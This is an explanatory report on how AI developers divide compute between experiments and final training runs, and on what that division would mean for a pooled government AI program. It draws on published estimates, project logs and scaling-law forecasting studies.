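# Experiment compute versus final-run compute in a consolidated AI program

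## What experiments and final runs are, and why a pooled program must choose between them

Companies that develop large AI models use computing power, or compute, for two kinds of work. They run experiments, most of them small, to find out which training methods work. They also do final runs, each of which produces a named model that the company releases, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both use the same chips. If a government pooled the compute of several developers in one program, the program's leaders would have to divide that compute between its largest run and experiments. A very large run might produce a more capable model than any single company could train, but it might also leave researchers too little compute to find better methods, which are the other way to make models more capable.

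### Units of compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers pay for chips by the hour, so they usually state compute budgets in GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that does most AI training, and a thousand GPUs running for a day supply 24,000 GPU-hours. Newer chips do more in an hour than older ones, so analysts measure a mixed fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. Five hundred chips that each work twice as fast as an H100 count as 1,000 H100-equivalents.

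The conversion from operations to chip time appears in Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times 3600}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second at the precision most developers use. At 25 percent utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million GPU-hours. Ten thousand chips would finish it in 47 days, and at $2 per GPU-hour it would cost around $22 million.

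Sometimes there is better evidence about the machines used than about the number of operations performed. For GPT-4.5, a much larger OpenAI model from early 2025, Epoch AI instead estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly price per chip. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Values near the middle (70,000 chips, 120 days, $2) give about 200 million GPU-hours and $400 million.

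The measured split between experiments and final runs depends on whether compute is counted in GPU-hours or FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs, jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. A program that gave half its GPU-hours to experiments would therefore give them less than half of its FLOP.

### One model from first idea to release

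Training has two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text. For example, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "Paris" more likely after "the capital of France is". Post-training turns the result into a usable product. The developer might train the model on sample answers or use reinforcement learning, such as rewarding it for solving mathematics problems correctly.

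Before either stage begins, the developer has to settle on a recipe. Suppose a hypothetical company plans a model with 10^25 FLOP of pretraining. (The figures that follow are illustrative and come from the formula above.) A researcher suggests putting more computer code into the training data. The test that uses the least compute is an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one ingredient to measure its effect. The researcher trains two small models that differ only in their share of code and compares them. Developers drop many ideas after a test like this.

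A gain that appears in a tiny model can vanish in a big one, so the researcher repeats a promising test at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. The company uses the results to fit a scaling law, a curve that predicts a model's error from its size, data or training compute. Suppose the error is 3.00, then 2.70, then 2.43. It falls by a tenth with each tenfold increase in compute, so if the pattern holds, it will be about 1.97 at 10^25 FLOP. The company adopts the change if this curve runs below the curve for the old recipe.

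The company then does a derisking run, a trial smaller than the planned final run, which is meant to test the whole recipe together and expose problems before the company commits the large budget. It might show that training becomes unstable after several weeks, or that the software loses a day's work whenever a chip fails. Around the same time, the company may use an existing model to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. After these steps, it starts the final pretraining run. It then tries several versions of post-training and releases one of the resulting models.

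| Step | Illustrative compute | Category |
|---|---|---|
| First ablation, two small models | 2 × 10^20 FLOP; 225 GPU-hours | Experiment |
| Three larger tests of the same idea | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP; 125,000 GPU-hours | Experiment |
| Derisking run | 10^24 FLOP; 1.1 million GPU-hours | Experiment |
| Generating synthetic data | Depends on the amount | Experiment |
| Pretraining of the released model | 10^25 FLOP; 11 million GPU-hours | Final run |
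| Post-training of the released version | 10^24 FLOP; 2.8 million GPU-hours at 10 percent utilization | Final run |
| Post-training of rejected versions | Depends on the number | Experiment |
| Answering customers' requests | Depends on demand | Outside R&D |

Testing one idea takes little compute compared with the final run, but taking a hundred ideas through the 10^23 test would use 12.5 million GPU-hours, more than the pretraining of the released model. This is part of why final runs use only a minority of research and development (R&D) compute at the companies for which estimates exist.

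In return, the company gets higher algorithmic efficiency, meaning it needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. If the old recipe needed 10^25 FLOP to reach the old model's level and the new recipe needs 5 × 10^24, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a run of 10^25 FLOP on the new recipe has the same effective compute as a run of 2 × 10^25 on the old one. A developer can therefore raise effective compute by doing a bigger run or by improving the recipe, and both use the same stock of chips.

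### Exact definitions and hard cases

Final-run compute is the compute used for the training, from pretraining through post-training, that produces the released version of a model. Experiment compute is all other R&D compute, including trials, failed runs and unreleased models. R&D compute excludes the compute used to serve customers. Epoch AI makes the same distinction, counting the run that directly produced the released version and excluding the derisking runs that prepared for it. Most computations can be classified by checking whether the released model's parameters came out of them, but four cases need more thought.

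If a developer trains a model, finds it disappointing and shelves it, all of that compute is experiment compute, even if the run was the biggest in the company's history. Denain and Wu treat unreleased models this way too. This looks odd, since the developer set out to make a product, and it is a limit of the definition that a run's category can depend on a decision made after the compute has been used. Anyone planning a budget in advance has to work with the intended final run and accept that it may later count as an experiment. A secretive state program might never publish a model, so if "release" meant publication, it would have no final runs. For such a program, the sensible reading is that a model is released when its developers hand it over to its intended users, inside or outside government.

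Conversely, a derisking run may turn out so well that the company sells the result as a smaller, cheaper model. Its compute then counts as final-run compute because the training produced a released version, even though the run also taught the researchers what they wanted to learn. Counting it in both categories would make the total exceed the chips' actual output. As a result, the accounts of a company that often releases its trial models will understate how much it experiments.

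Synthetic data is also hard to assign to a single final run, because several models may use it. Suppose a developer spends 3 million GPU-hours generating mathematics solutions and trains three models on them. One could assign a million hours to each model, or divide the hours by how much of the data each model used, but any such rule is arbitrary. Denain and Wu list synthetic data with the work outside the final run, and the definition here does the same. This matters for the starvation question because generating data can be closer to buying raw material than to testing an idea, so a large experiment share does not prove that a developer explores a great deal. A program could cut its data generation, and so its experiment compute, without running fewer ablations.

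Developers also build several products on one base model, the model produced by pretraining. OpenAI's o-series reasoning models are an example. Epoch AI presumed that OpenAI had built them on GPT-4o and its smaller version, and estimated that the extra training took between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as the base model. The rule is to count the base once. If the base took 2 × 10^25 FLOP and a reasoning model added 10 percent, the two releases together used 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting the base in both releases would give 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost double the compute that the final runs used.

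### The idea of a consolidated program

A consolidated program is a single state-directed project that controls compute formerly held by several developers. The proposal people most often cite as its origin was looser. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" first among the key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The program, named after the wartime American effort that built the first atomic bombs, would aim to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at every cognitive task. The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX" rating,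 which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before others. Neither step would pool compute, because a company with a long contract and priority for new chips would still run its own cluster and choose its own experiments.

Pooling enters with Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI of what such a project would mean for the size of training runs. They gave it three defining features:

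- The US government initiates the project.
- The project consolidates private-sector AI resources, such as compute.
- Total investment in compute reaches a share of US GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at its peak.

Those peaks were 0.4 and 0.8 percent of GDP, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year when they wrote. They estimated that the project could carry out a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, but said they were neither recommending nor predicting one.

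As of late 2026, no public US government measure fits that description, although comparisons to the Manhattan Project are common. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) traces them through American policy debate and quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The closest actual program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established by executive order in November 2025. The order calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025), but the mission has a different purpose. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as an effort under the Department of Energy to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade.

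The Genesis Mission clearly has the first of the three features but lacks the second. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion to the mission's consortium in October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. A compute credit lets someone else use a company's machines for a while, but the company keeps control of them. The amount is also far too small for the third feature, at about a fiftieth of the lower GDP benchmark.

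Other American initiatives in 2026 concern oversight or ownership. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House that Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes as formal self-regulation. Trump has looked into government stakes in AI companies (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested a 5 percent holding for US sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A minority shareholder does not decide which experiments run on which chips. The sponsors of one bill in Congress instead want to ban artificial superintelligence and set up a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). These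 measures are all American, and other governments, including China's, may have taken their own.

### The starvation argument

The worry about a consolidated program is that a government, having pooled the country's AI compute, will want a result to match, most obviously the largest model ever trained. That run would occupy chips that researchers would otherwise have used for experiments. With fewer experiments, or only small ones, researchers would find fewer improvements, and algorithmic efficiency would rise more slowly. The program would then end up with less effective compute than a smaller run and more experiments would have given it. The loss might not show in the first model, which would benefit from what the separate companies had already learned, but it would show in later models.

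The timing of experiments matters as much as their share of compute. Halving the final run improves that model only if the extra experiments more than double algorithmic efficiency and finish before the run starts. Later improvements help the next model. A program can't always avoid the wait by spending more. Berg and Ho caution that scaling experiments and derisking runs take time, and suggest that this may be part of why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

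The argument can fail at any of its steps. A pool might be so large that experiments gain compute even after enough is set aside for the giant run. Small experiments might reveal nearly everything researchers need to know about large models, in which case a modest allowance for experiments would be enough. Progress might depend more on good researchers than on the chips they use. Concentration could also have benefits. Rival companies presumably repeat many of one another's experiments in secret, and a single program could run each of them once and put the savings into the final run. If some problems and abilities appear only at the largest scale, that run would also be an experiment that no number of smaller ones could replace.

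## How developers divide their compute today

Developers rarely publish how they divide compute between experiments and final runs. Estimates or logs exist for at least eight cases, and in six of them final runs took less than half of R&D compute.

Three of the cases are companies. Epoch AI estimated the split for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later did the same for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

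The other five are research projects that kept records of chip time. Researchers made most of these counts to estimate carbon emissions, which depend on how long the chips run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) covers its predecessors. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) covers Moshi, a model from the French lab Kyutai that holds spoken conversations. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) covers BLOOM, a multilingual model that a workshop of over a thousand researchers built on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer.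 Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives a budget for SmolLM3, a model small enough for a phone.

| Developer or project | Final-run share | Method | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% of about $5 billion | Epoch AI: press reports of spending, estimated cost of released models | Size and length of the GPT-4.5 run |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% of $141 million | Denain and Wu: prospectus, estimated cost of released models | One video model; 12.2% without it |
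| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% of $216 million | Denain and Wu: same method | Total leaves out the company's own hardware |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% of 8.34 million GPU-hours | Morrison and colleagues, 2026: logs | Synthetic data counted separately |
| Earlier OLMo models | About 59% of 1.65 million GPU-hours | Morrison and colleagues, 2025: logs | Some unreleased models counted as final runs |
| Moshi | Under 4% of about 3 million GPU-hours | López-Rauhut and colleagues: logs | An unusually novel model |
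| BLOOM | 31% of 3.46 million GPU-hours | Luccioni and colleagues: logs | Covers one machine, with two types of chip |
| SmolLM3 | 63% of 437,760 GPU-hours | Hugging Face: project budget | No post-training |

The company figures include research that never fed into any released model, while the project figures include only the runs that staff assigned to that project. Morrison, Smith and Strubell treat the similarity between Olmo 3's share and the three companies' shares as corroboration. The similarity is somewhat reassuring, but part of it may be coincidence.

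### How Epoch AI matched spending to models

Each company estimate divides the cost of final runs by total R&D compute spending. OpenAI's total came from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which journalists later described. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute that year, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion of R&D compute in all. The total would be $6 billion and the final-run share 8 percent with a three-year schedule, or $4 billion and 12 percent with no adjustment. The 2024 figures also relied on projections for the last quarter.

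The numerator is less certain. It covers models that OpenAI released or announced up to the end of March 2025, because a developer pays for training some months before the public sees the model. Most of it is GPT-4.5, which cost about $400 million by the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, out of roughly $480 million for all the final runs. GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion, or 24 percent of R&D compute, if the cluster size, duration and hourly price were all at the top of their ranges, and $130 million, or under 3 percent, if all three were at the bottom. The 9.6 percent figure could therefore be far off, but it is hard to find assumptions that would make final runs more than half of R&D compute.

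Denain and Wu had firmer spending totals for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, taken from their prospectuses. They matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025, and applied the same one-quarter shift to Z.ai. Both companies publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate how many operations each model took to train. They converted operations to dollars with the formula given earlier, assuming 15 to 35 percent utilization in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

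These assumptions matter, since a run costs 2.3 times as much at 15 percent utilization as at 35 percent. To measure the resulting uncertainty, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. They gave every model the same utilization and price within each repetition because they reasoned that both depend mostly on the market and the period. An error in either one therefore shifts the cost of all the models together and does not average out.

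MiniMax's share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose training compute the company did not disclose in enough detail. Denain and Wu's median estimate is $18 million, with a 90 percent interval of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's final-run share to 12.2 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. They point out that this is too low, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's final-run share of 12.3 percent is somewhat too high, because its reported R&D compute covers fees to outside providers but omits machines that it owns or leases.

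### Spending, chip time and operations

A simple formula shows how much Denain and Wu's caveat about the lower utilization of experiments could matter. Let final runs take a share *s* of GPU-hours, and let *u<sub>f</sub>* and *u<sub>e</sub>* be the utilization of final runs and experiments. Then:

$$\text{final-run share of FLOP} = \frac{s\,u_f}{s\,u_f + (1-s)\,u_e}$$

If OpenAI's final runs reached 30 percent utilization and its experiments 15 percent, final runs would account for 17.5 percent of FLOP, compared with 9.6 percent of spending. For final runs to account for half of FLOP, they would have to use chips more than nine times as efficiently as experiments, which is hard to believe. Morrison, Smith and Strubell raise the same caveat about efficiency but write that counting operations would widen the gap between experiments and final runs. In this calculation, counting operations narrows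 it.

Denain and Wu do not estimate how much less efficient experiments are than final runs. Morrison and colleagues' data on Olmo 3 give a hint, because they measured electricity as well as time. Experiments took 82.2 percent of the GPU-hours and 80.9 percent of the GPU energy, so a chip running an experiment drew about 8 percent less power on average than one in a final run. Power is only a rough guide to useful work, though a waiting chip draws much less than a busy one. In reinforcement learning, some of the chips spent three-quarters of their time waiting for others to finish writing answers, and drew 130 to 220 watts, while pretraining chips drew over 600. This waste occurred in final runs as well as experiments, which may be one reason the difference is small. The difference could be wider in a company's bill, because the company also pays for chips that sit idle between jobs, which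 belong to no run and may never enter a project's log.

Older chips cause a similar distortion in the BLOOM figure. The project used 2.2 million hours on Nvidia V100s and 1.24 million on newer A100s. The final run took 1.08 million hours, all on A100s, so nearly all the experiments ran on V100s. An A100 has about two and a half times the peak speed of a V100, so at equal utilization the final run would have used about half of the FLOP, compared with 31 percent of the GPU-hours. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, gives a third figure, 37 percent, which is a share of emissions. The project also released some of the intermediate models to the public, and their training would count as final-run compute under the definition used here.

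### Olmo 3 stage by stage

The Olmo 3 project produced models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, each in one version that reasons at length and another that answers directly. The logs cover six kinds of work. Mid-training follows pretraining and is a shorter period of training on carefully chosen data. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on sample answers, and preference optimization trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning needs two groups of chips, called generators and trainers. Generators run the model as it writes attempts at a problem, and trainers adjust the model according to how well the attempts did.

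| Stage | Final runs, GPU-hours | Experiments, GPU-hours | Experiment share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 2,789,689 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,418,870 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 278,342 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, trainers | 35,605 | 467,444 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, generators | 79,537 | 830,044 | 91.3% |

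Pretraining has the lowest experiment share because its final runs are so large. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took 1.05 million GPU-hours, about 70 percent of all final-run compute in the project. The final preference-optimization runs took between 225 and 775 GPU-hours each, so a hundred full runs would have used less compute than pretraining the smaller model once, which took 234,475 GPU-hours. The later stages have high experiment shares partly because repeating them takes so little compute.

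Most of the experiment compute went to the early stages. Pretraining experiments used 41 percent of it and mid-training experiments another 35 percent, while preference optimization used under 1 percent. Mid-training had the highest ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute. The team used 39 GPU-hours on experiments for every GPU-hour in that stage's final runs, mostly to find out which data mixtures worked best.

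Reinforcement learning may change this balance. It already took 17 percent of the project's compute, counting experiments and final runs together. The reasoning version of the larger model needed 96,561 GPU-hours of post-training of its own, compared with 7,128 for the direct version, because it wrote much longer attempts and trained for more steps. As final post-training runs grow, trying several versions of them also takes more compute.

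The 8.34 million GPU-hours exclude synthetic data generation, which took another 4.9 million hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. Frontier uses AMD chips, so its hours are not comparable with H100 hours. Measured by emissions from electricity instead, final runs were 19 percent of the total without synthetic data and 16 percent with it.

### The conflict over the earlier OLMo models

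Two later papers give different figures for the generation before Olmo 3. Morrison, Smith and Strubell recall that experiments made up about half of total compute. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute two-thirds of the project's environmental impact to the released models, which leaves one-third for experiments.

The 2025 paper supports the second reading. Morrison and colleagues found that development had about half the impact of training. Experiments used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity and final runs used 913, so experiments accounted for about a third of the total. The later paper seems to have misreported half of the final runs' use as half of the total. Experiments made up a larger share of GPU-hours, at 41 percent (680,000 of 1.65 million).

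The 913 megawatt-hours also include 84 megawatt-hours used to train six models that the institute built for internal experiments and never released. Counting that electricity under experiments raises their share of the total to about 40 percent.

The correction makes the change between generations look bigger, with the experiment share of GPU-hours doubling from 41 to 82 percent. Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the increase to the number of stages, since a project that only pretrains a model has one main round of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six. But the number of stages can't explain all of the increase, because the experiment share was still about 79 percent in Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training, the stages that the earlier experiments covered. Even in those stages, the institute was experimenting much more per unit of final training than before. The earlier count also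 covers several released models, which may have shared the same experiments.

### Novelty and the size of experiments

Moshi has the lowest final-run share in the table and the most detailed records. Kyutai gave López-Rauhut and colleagues the logs of 3,534 runs from the nine months it took to develop the model. Design and tuning used 71 percent of the compute. Debugging and failed runs used almost 14 percent, and the final runs used less than 4 percent. Another 11 percent went to ablations and safety analyses, mostly after the final model existed and so too late to improve it. Kyutai ran many of those ablations to justify its choices in a scientific paper.

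The split varied greatly between the parts of Moshi. The system starts from a text model called Helium, which Kyutai trained by fairly standard methods. Developing Helium took about 6.5 times as much compute as its final run alone, so the final run took 15 percent of the total, close to the share for Olmo 3. The main speech model was much more novel, and developing it took about 40 times as much compute as its final runs alone. López-Rauhut and colleagues argue that developers of text models can rely on years of published scaling laws and test ideas on small models, whereas Kyutai had little comparable guidance for speech and had to run more of its experiments at scale.

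Kyutai adapted its main model into a text-to-speech system to create training data. The hard design work was already complete, and final runs took 8 to 11 percent of the compute in each stage of the new system, compared with 1 to 4 percent for the main model. A program that tries a new kind of system should expect to use a larger share of its compute on experiments than one that repeats a known design.

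Most of Kyutai's runs for Moshi were small, but the large ones used most of the compute. Excluding Helium, the 13 percent of runs that each used more than about one GPU-month (730 GPU-hours) accounted for nearly 89 percent of the compute. The 19 largest, at more than three GPU-years each, together used 30 percent.

Some experiments were as large as the final run. By the published percentages, the final pretraining run of the main model took about five GPU-years. Pretraining runs of more than five GPU-years used some 56 GPU-years in total, so most of them must have been experiments. Only four of the 1,472 failed runs used more than a GPU-year, because researchers usually noticed the problem and stopped them early.

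Other projects also used much of their experiment compute on large models. At the Allen Institute, about 70 percent of the development cost of the earlier OLMo models came from experiments with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the same sizes as the main releases. But these runs were short, and on average each used about a three-hundredth of the electricity of the OLMo 2 final run of the same size. In the BLOOM project, a single trial model with 104 billion parameters, more than half the size of the final model, took 23 percent of the electricity.

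### Followers and inherited recipes

Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments. It can read the leaders' papers, hear rumors, study how their models behave or train on their output. Even knowing that something is possible saves effort, because researchers can drop other directions. If they are right, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final runs.

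MiniMax fits the hypothesis. Its final-run share is more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai is also a follower, but its share is close to OpenAI's, so it does not fit. The support from MiniMax depends largely on the uncertain estimate for Hailuo. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

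The project logs are just as mixed. Hugging Face seems to have saved on experiments for SmolLM3 by following earlier work. It began with a design similar to Meta's Llama models and a recipe from its own SmolLM2, and then ran more than 100 ablations. The standard ablation trained a one-billion-parameter model on eight H100s for a day and a half, or about 290 GPU-hours. The ablations took 115,200 GPU-hours in total, the main run took 276,480, and debugging and a restart after an unexpected problem at scale took another 46,080. Olmo 3 was also well behind the frontier, but its final run used about 21 percent of the compute on the comparable stages, against 63 percent for SmolLM3.

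An organization's final-run share does not consistently rise or fall with experience either. Hugging Face's first large language model project was BLOOM, built by a workshop it started. SmolLM3 came several projects later and had a much higher final-run share. The Allen Institute's share fell between its earlier models and Olmo 3.

Differences in what counts as part of a project may explain some of this. López-Rauhut and colleagues note that Kyutai built Moshi from scratch just after its founding, so the logs cover nearly all the exploration. An established lab draws on earlier work whose compute doesn't appear in its current logs. A low experiment share can mean that a developer needs few experiments, ran them years ago, or relied on experiments someone else ran.

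### Newer figures for the largest developers

The most recent estimates for large developers do not separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. R&D made up about 60 percent of the company's compute spending, but the reports do not break down the $4.1 billion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) has newer estimates of the total compute available to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceX's AI business. These estimates combine R&D with serving customers, so they do not show the share used for final runs.

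Denain and Wu hoped that share offerings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would bring better data. But a prospectus that states R&D compute would supply only the denominator. Someone would still have to estimate the cost of each final run, which is harder when a company keeps the size of its models secret than it was for MiniMax and Z.ai.

### Average shares and the value of more compute

These shares don't show what would happen if a developer moved some compute from one use to the other. Suppose two developers each spend 90 units of compute on experiments and 10 on a final run, so both report a final-run share of 10 percent. At the first, the most promising experiments came early, and the last 10 units spent on experiments raised algorithmic efficiency by only 1 percent. Moving those units to the final run would double its size and almost double the model's effective compute. At the second,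 the last 10 units went to the large trials that proved a new method, which tripled algorithmic efficiency. Moving them to the final run would cut effective compute by a third.

Companies have strong reasons to divide their compute well, but their aims differ from those of a state program. OpenAI's final runs in the 2024 estimate included text models of several sizes, a video generator and a series of reasoning models, and one experiment could help several of them. A company that serves millions of customers also has reason to keep its models small, because a larger model costs more each time someone uses it. Competition may lead a company to release a model early to match a rival, or to repeat experiments that the rival has already done in secret. A program with one main model, few users and no domestic rivals might sensibly choose a different split. To find it, the program would need to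 work out the optimal allocation for its own aims rather than rely on an industry average.

Annual shares can also understate how much of a developer's compute a large run uses while it is under way. With the mid-range figures, GPT-4.5's final run was about 8 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending for 2024. Epoch AI thinks the run lasted from about May to September and used perhaps 70,000 H100s. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 384,000 H100s at the end of that year; the company had fewer during the summer. The run therefore probably used more than 18 percent of OpenAI's total computing capacity, which includes the chips that served customers, and a larger share of the capacity available to researchers.

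## What small experiments can and cannot reveal about a large run

A large final run leaves fewer chips for experiments, but that matters less if small experiments can answer researchers' questions. How small an experiment can be depends on the question. For a settled training recipe, developers have forecast the large run's error from runs with a few hundred to a thousand times less compute. But in the largest published study of reinforcement learning, the trials used to make the main choices each took about a sixth as much compute as the biggest run.

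### From a ladder of small models to a forecast

A forecast starts with a ladder, a series of models of increasing size that the developer trains with the same recipe. For each model the developer measures the loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls as compute rises, but only toward a floor, since nobody can predict ordinary text perfectly. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a common form of the curve:

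$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here *C* is training compute and *E* is the floor. *A* and *α* determine how far above the floor the small models are and how quickly the gap closes. The developer finds the values that best fit the ladder, then puts the planned run's compute budget into the formula.

The developer also has to choose hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The best values change with model size, and searching for them on a full-size model would take too much compute. In hyperparameter transfer, researchers instead tune a small model and adjust its settings by rule as the model grows. The best-known rules, called μP, adjust each layer's learning rate according to its width, so that a training step changes the layer's output by a similar amount in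 small and large models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that settings tuned this way have carried over to models orders of magnitude larger. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that the best settings for a short run must also be adjusted to suit a longer one.

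Derisking runs then check the forecast. A loss much higher than the curve predicts means a problem with the recipe, the software or the curve. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) explains that small models alone cannot establish that their results will hold for large ones, so someone has to train at a larger scale to find out.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer trains three models with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and measures losses of 2.60, 2.40 and 2.24. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, or four-fifths as much. If every further increase achieves four-fifths of the one before, the total fall from 2.60 will be 0.20 / (1 − 0.8) = 1.00, which puts the floor at 1.60. The gap above the floor is 1.00 at 10^20 FLOP and shrinks by a fifth with each tenfold increase (*α* is about 0.097). A run of 10^25 FLOP is five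 such increases away:

$$L(10^{25}) = 1.60 + 1.00 \times 0.8^5 \approx 1.93$$

The ladder used about a thousandth of the compute of the run it predicts, but the forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. The next table shows how the forecast changes if the middle measurement is off by 0.01, or 0.4 percent, and the other two stay the same.

| Loss at 10^21 FLOP | Fitted floor | Forecast at 10^23 | Forecast at 10^25 |
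|---|---|---|---|
| 2.39 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
| 2.41 | 0.80 | 2.09 | 1.83 |

The forecasts differ by 0.04 one step beyond the ladder and by 0.17 three steps beyond. Real ladders have more models and repeated runs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to independent samples of runs on models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data and diverged further out, mostly because the estimated floors varied. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also describes uncertainty growing with distance from the pilot runs.

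Small errors in loss also correspond to large errors in compute. Qiu and colleagues point out that when *α* is as low as 0.05, a 2 percent change in loss is equivalent to a 40 percent change in compute. A developer with a forecast accurate to 1 or 2 percent may therefore be reassured that a run will work but still be unable to tell which of two similar recipes is better.

### Forecasts that have held up

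Forecasts are most accurate when the recipe stays the same. *ArchSpace* (2026) fitted curves to a ladder of smaller runs and froze the curves before training models at larger budgets. Every prediction was within 0.5 percent of the measured loss, and the average error was 0.32 percent.

Delphi, a set of 88 runs from the open research project Marin, allows a longer extrapolation. *Meta Models* (2026) compares ways of predicting the loss of Delphi's seven largest runs from 81 smaller ones, which used 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest run used 10^23 FLOP, 333 times as much as the largest of the 81. The Delphi team's forecast was off by an average of 0.018 nats, the usual unit of loss, while a standard scaling law was off by 0.149. On the curve in the worked example, going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.13, so an error of 0.149 would exceed the benefit of using ten times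 the compute. A newer method, which corrected the standard law using details of each run's configuration, had an average error of 0.009, but its error at 10^23 FLOP was 0.032.

Often a developer needs to know only which of two options is better. Magnusson and colleagues tested how well small models predict this for training data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starts for each combination. Then they checked how often the results from small models ranked two collections in the same order as the results from the largest models. Models with 150 million parameters, which took roughly 2 percent as much compute as the largest, gave the same order about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes did no better for the same compute than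 ranking the collections by results at one size.

The result depended heavily on the measure of success. A very small model gets most hard questions wrong whatever its training data, so its score provides little information about the data. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability the model gave to the correct answer, models with 0.01 percent of the target compute predicted more than 80 percent of the choices on five benchmarks, including two coding tests. On two mathematics benchmarks, the small models were still nearly useless.

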